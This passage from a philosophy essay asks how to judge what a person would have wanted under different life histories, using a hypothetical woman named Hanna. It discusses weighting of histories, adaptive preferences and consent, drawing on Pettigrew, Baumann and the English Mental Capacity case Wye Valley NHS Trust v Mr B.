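Suppose the interpreter counts one vote per history on each question. Schooling wins by two to one, and so does keeping the wages. Hanna wants both after a typical upbringing, so the result matches that history's answer in full, although it has only one vote. If the votes are for complete answers instead, each answer gets one. If the interpreter adds Hanna's actual life as a fourth history, the vote on each question is tied two to two.

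He could instead give the histories different weights.

| History | Weight | Wants schooling | Wants to keep her wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical upbringing | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| More information | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| No threat of shunning | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Total weight for "yes" | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The weights most plausibly express how much each history ought to count. If so, the 0.7 is a degree of support, and it would be a mistake to report it as a 70% chance that Hanna would have wanted to keep her wages. It would be a probability if each weight were the chance that Hanna's life would have gone that way, but these chances are hard to make sense of, because the histories can overlap and someone picked them for their relevance, not their likelihood. The weights could also express how good the evidence is for each history, but a history can be well supported by evidence and still be irrelevant.

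The weight an interpreter gives the informed history decides the question, because that is the only history in which she doesn't want schooling. The total for schooling is always 1 minus that weight, so lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.45 produces a majority for schooling, and raising it to 0.55 produces a majority against.

The most developed account of such weights concerns a person's actual past, present and possible future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that someone whose values change should decide by taking a weighted average of the value each of these selves gives the outcome. Applying this to Hanna would take account of how strongly she wants something in each life. Suppose schooling is worth 10 to her after a typical upbringing, −40 with more information and 30 without the threat. The weighted average is 2 − 20 + 9 = −9, so the result is now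 against schooling rather than a tie.

Pettigrew finds few constraints on the weights, and describes those few as closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories or values. A Hanna who learned about the savings last week shares nearly all of the actual Hanna's life, so she would get the most weight, and she doesn't want schooling. The elders would like this rule, because what connects the two women includes everything the elders taught them. A schoolteacher might give her less weight for the same reason. The weights are value judgments even when written as decimals, but writing them that way lets a reader change them and see how the result changes.

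### Choosing by purpose

Often the interpreter doesn't need to combine the histories, because his reason for asking favours one of them.

An explanation of why Hanna turned down a college place last September should use her actual life, because she refused with the fears she actually had. Lewis likewise interprets Karl from the evidence and training that Karl really had. If Hanna had come from town, she might have accepted, but the wishes she would have had then don't explain why she refused.

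If Hanna were unconscious and someone had to decide for her, the best starting point would be her life up to that day, together with the relevant facts she lacked. Similarly, the law of England and Wales requires people deciding for a patient to consider her past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values likely to influence her if she could decide. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *There are more things in heaven and earth that are dreamt of* (2025), for example, presents continued treatment as being in the best interests of YD, a patient in a prolonged disorder of consciousness, although the medical situation might objectively appear hopeless. Replacing YD's values with typical ones could have defeated the purpose of asking what YD would have wanted.

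To judge whether someone's consent counts, we have to imagine a history without whatever puts that consent in doubt. For Hanna's wages, that means removing the lie about the savings and any threat that made her pay. But even if she would have shared her wages without the lie or any threat, the elders did not have her informed agreement. Similarly, if you take my car without asking, you don't have my permission, even if I would gladly have lent it to you.

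An official designing a policy for thousands of people needs to know what they will tend to want, so a typical history for them is usually the most useful. But the policy may change what they want. One test of a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without removing any options, is whether they are happy with it afterwards, "as judged by themselves". Building on work by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child. The new parent loves the child so much that he approves of the government's methods when he learns about them. The policy passes the test because it changed the person judging it. In a later paper on nudges, Pettigrew looks for a better test using his weighted averages, so the official would again have to choose weights.

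Purpose doesn't always determine which reference history to use either, because two officials with the same aim may compare Hanna with different groups. But it does rule out some bad arguments. For example, a ministry's forecast that most women like Hanna would enrol doesn't justify ignoring her when she declines.

### Harmful to acquire but right to follow

Sometimes two verdicts conflict only because they are about different times. It can be bad for someone to acquire an adaptive preference even if the preference accurately reflects what is good for her once she has it.

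Suppose Hanna lost her love of books at fourteen because the elders had ruled out school. Someone who cared about her at the time had good reason to prevent this, since she would lose something she valued and get little in return. At thirty, she has close friends on the farm, enjoys working with the cows and finds reading tedious. Three years of college might now make her miserable. Her sister can consistently say that the elders harmed Hanna, that they should not do the same to the next girl, and that Hanna should stay where she is.

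Pettigrew gives an example with a similar structure. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer around age forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. Before conceiving, she has every reason to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange it for the healthy one she could have had. Her later preference is sincere, and it would be cruel to tell her to give it up, but it does not make conceiving now a good decision.

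On this view, what the elders did when Hanna was fourteen was still wrong, and she can hold them responsible for it. The view may seem to reward them, since the farm suits her better the more thoroughly they change her. But not every adapted preference is a good guide. Even if she is content to hand over her wages, she will have no savings when she is old.

The claim that Hanna would have wanted to study may therefore be a good objection to how the elders raised her but a poor reason to enrol her now. The interpreter should say whether he is judging the change at fourteen or advising Hanna at thirty.

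### Whether one of the lives was better

Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, argues that there may be no fact about which of a person's possible lives would be best for them. If so, we can't use the simpler method of finding out which life would have been best for Hanna and adopting her wishes in that one.

Baumann's example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. If she has one, she will come to strongly prefer being a mother, and if she doesn't, being childless. Either way, she will be happy with her decision. Baumann sets her present preferences aside because she is choosing for her future self, but her two possible future selves prefer opposite choices. Following the self whose world is closer to the present one doesn't help, because which world seems closer depends on what she decides.

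Baumann concludes that a score for how far a person gets what she wants is relative to the range of options she considers. Suppose the worst option scores 0, the best scores 1, and Hanna's life on the farm scores 0.78. If she then hears about engineering and likes it better than anything she had considered, her life on the farm might drop to 0.58 although nothing on the farm has changed. Using such scores to decide which Simone gets more of what she wants, when each has different options, would be like calling the runner-up in a high jump a better athlete than someone who came third in a marathon.

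He thinks happiness is no easier to compare. One future self might be capable of greater happiness than the other, so a self near her own maximum might still be the less happy of the two. One might distinguish five degrees of happiness and the other fifteen, with no correct way to match them. They might also judge happiness by different standards. If Hanna on the farm valued closeness to her family and Hanna in town valued her independence, each could correctly call herself the happier by her own standard.

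This last point assumes that both standards are legitimate, which someone with a firm view of human flourishing may deny. The argument about scores counts mostly against one way of measuring. Pettigrew, whose averages require comparisons between selves, discusses several other ways to fix the scale. Baumann says he hasn't proved rational choice impossible in such cases, and he accepts that we can compare a good life with a bad one. If Hanna's life on the farm included regular beatings, his argument wouldn't stop us from calling a peaceful life in town better. His argument matters when both lives would go well and she would be glad of whichever she had.

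Even then, D(Hanna, H) is unaffected. The interpreter can still find out that she would have wanted to study if she had grown up in town. But he shouldn't conclude from this that the life in town would have been better for her. If he averages the strength of her wishes across lives, he also has to explain how he put them on one scale.

### When the person has already answered

Baumann could set Simone's present preferences aside because the question was about Simone's future good. But Hanna is thirty, and if she says that she doesn't want to go to college, nobody may enrol her on the grounds that a Hanna with a different history would have gone. The law of England and Wales is clear about this for medical treatment. Jackson (2015) explains in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* that an adult who is capable of deciding has an absolute right to refuse treatment, however unwise the decision, and doesn't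 have to justify it to anyone.

The case itself was harder because Mr B lacked that capacity. He was 73, had lived with paranoid schizophrenia since his twenties and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. His foot was so badly infected that he would probably die within days unless surgeons amputated it. With the operation he might live for a few years, but he refused it. The hospital argued that the wishes of a person without capacity should in principle carry less weight. Jackson disagreed, holding that such wishes may deserve very great weight or none, depending on the case, but should not be automatically discounted. He talked with Mr B for over an hour and then refused permission to operate against Mr B's will.

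He also declined to ask what Mr B would have wanted without his illness, because Mr B's beliefs had been part of him for so long that imagining him without them was no more meaningful than imagining an "unmusical Mozart". This seems right for Mr B, and it should make an interpreter hesitate before imagining Hanna without her faith. It is a weaker reason to ignore the threat of shunning, however long she has lived with it, because other people are still making that threat and could stop.

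A person's present preference may also not reflect their values. Pettigrew imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values have not really changed, and that fear is making him want something that conflicts with them. Brenda, by contrast, converted after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà*, before she knew she was about to die, so her wish for a priest is her own. If Hanna rejects college an hour after a frightening sermon, her sister should ask again on a quiet weekday. She should be just as ready to ask again if Hanna accepts while angry at the elders.

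So a capable adult's refusal should always prevail over a counterfactual when the question is what others may do to her. When the question is what she really wants, her answer should prevail if it is steady, she knows the main facts, and she isn't answering under threat. If one of these conditions fails, it is better to fix the problem and ask her than to calculate what she would have said. Hanna's sister can show her the elders' accounts this week, and then Hanna can report D(Hanna, informed) herself.

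### What to put in the report

When asking a person is impossible or not enough, a report of what they would have wanted should include five things. The example entries are for the claim that Hanna would have wanted schooling.

1. *The history used.* Hanna grows up in her own community, but nobody there threatens to shun people who leave to study.
2. *How far back it reaches.* It begins when she was three, just before talk of shunning started to frighten her.
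3. *The evidence.* She loved her cousin's schoolbooks until she was fourteen, and women from a similar community without shunning more often want to study. Nobody has observed Hanna herself without the threat.
4. *The values relied on.* The interpreter thinks that families wrong a daughter by cutting her off for studying. He does not think that her faith or her mother's wish to keep her nearby was unfair pressure.
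5. *Whether another reasonable history reverses the answer.* It does. If the threat remains and Hanna learns only last week that the savings don't exist, she does not want schooling.
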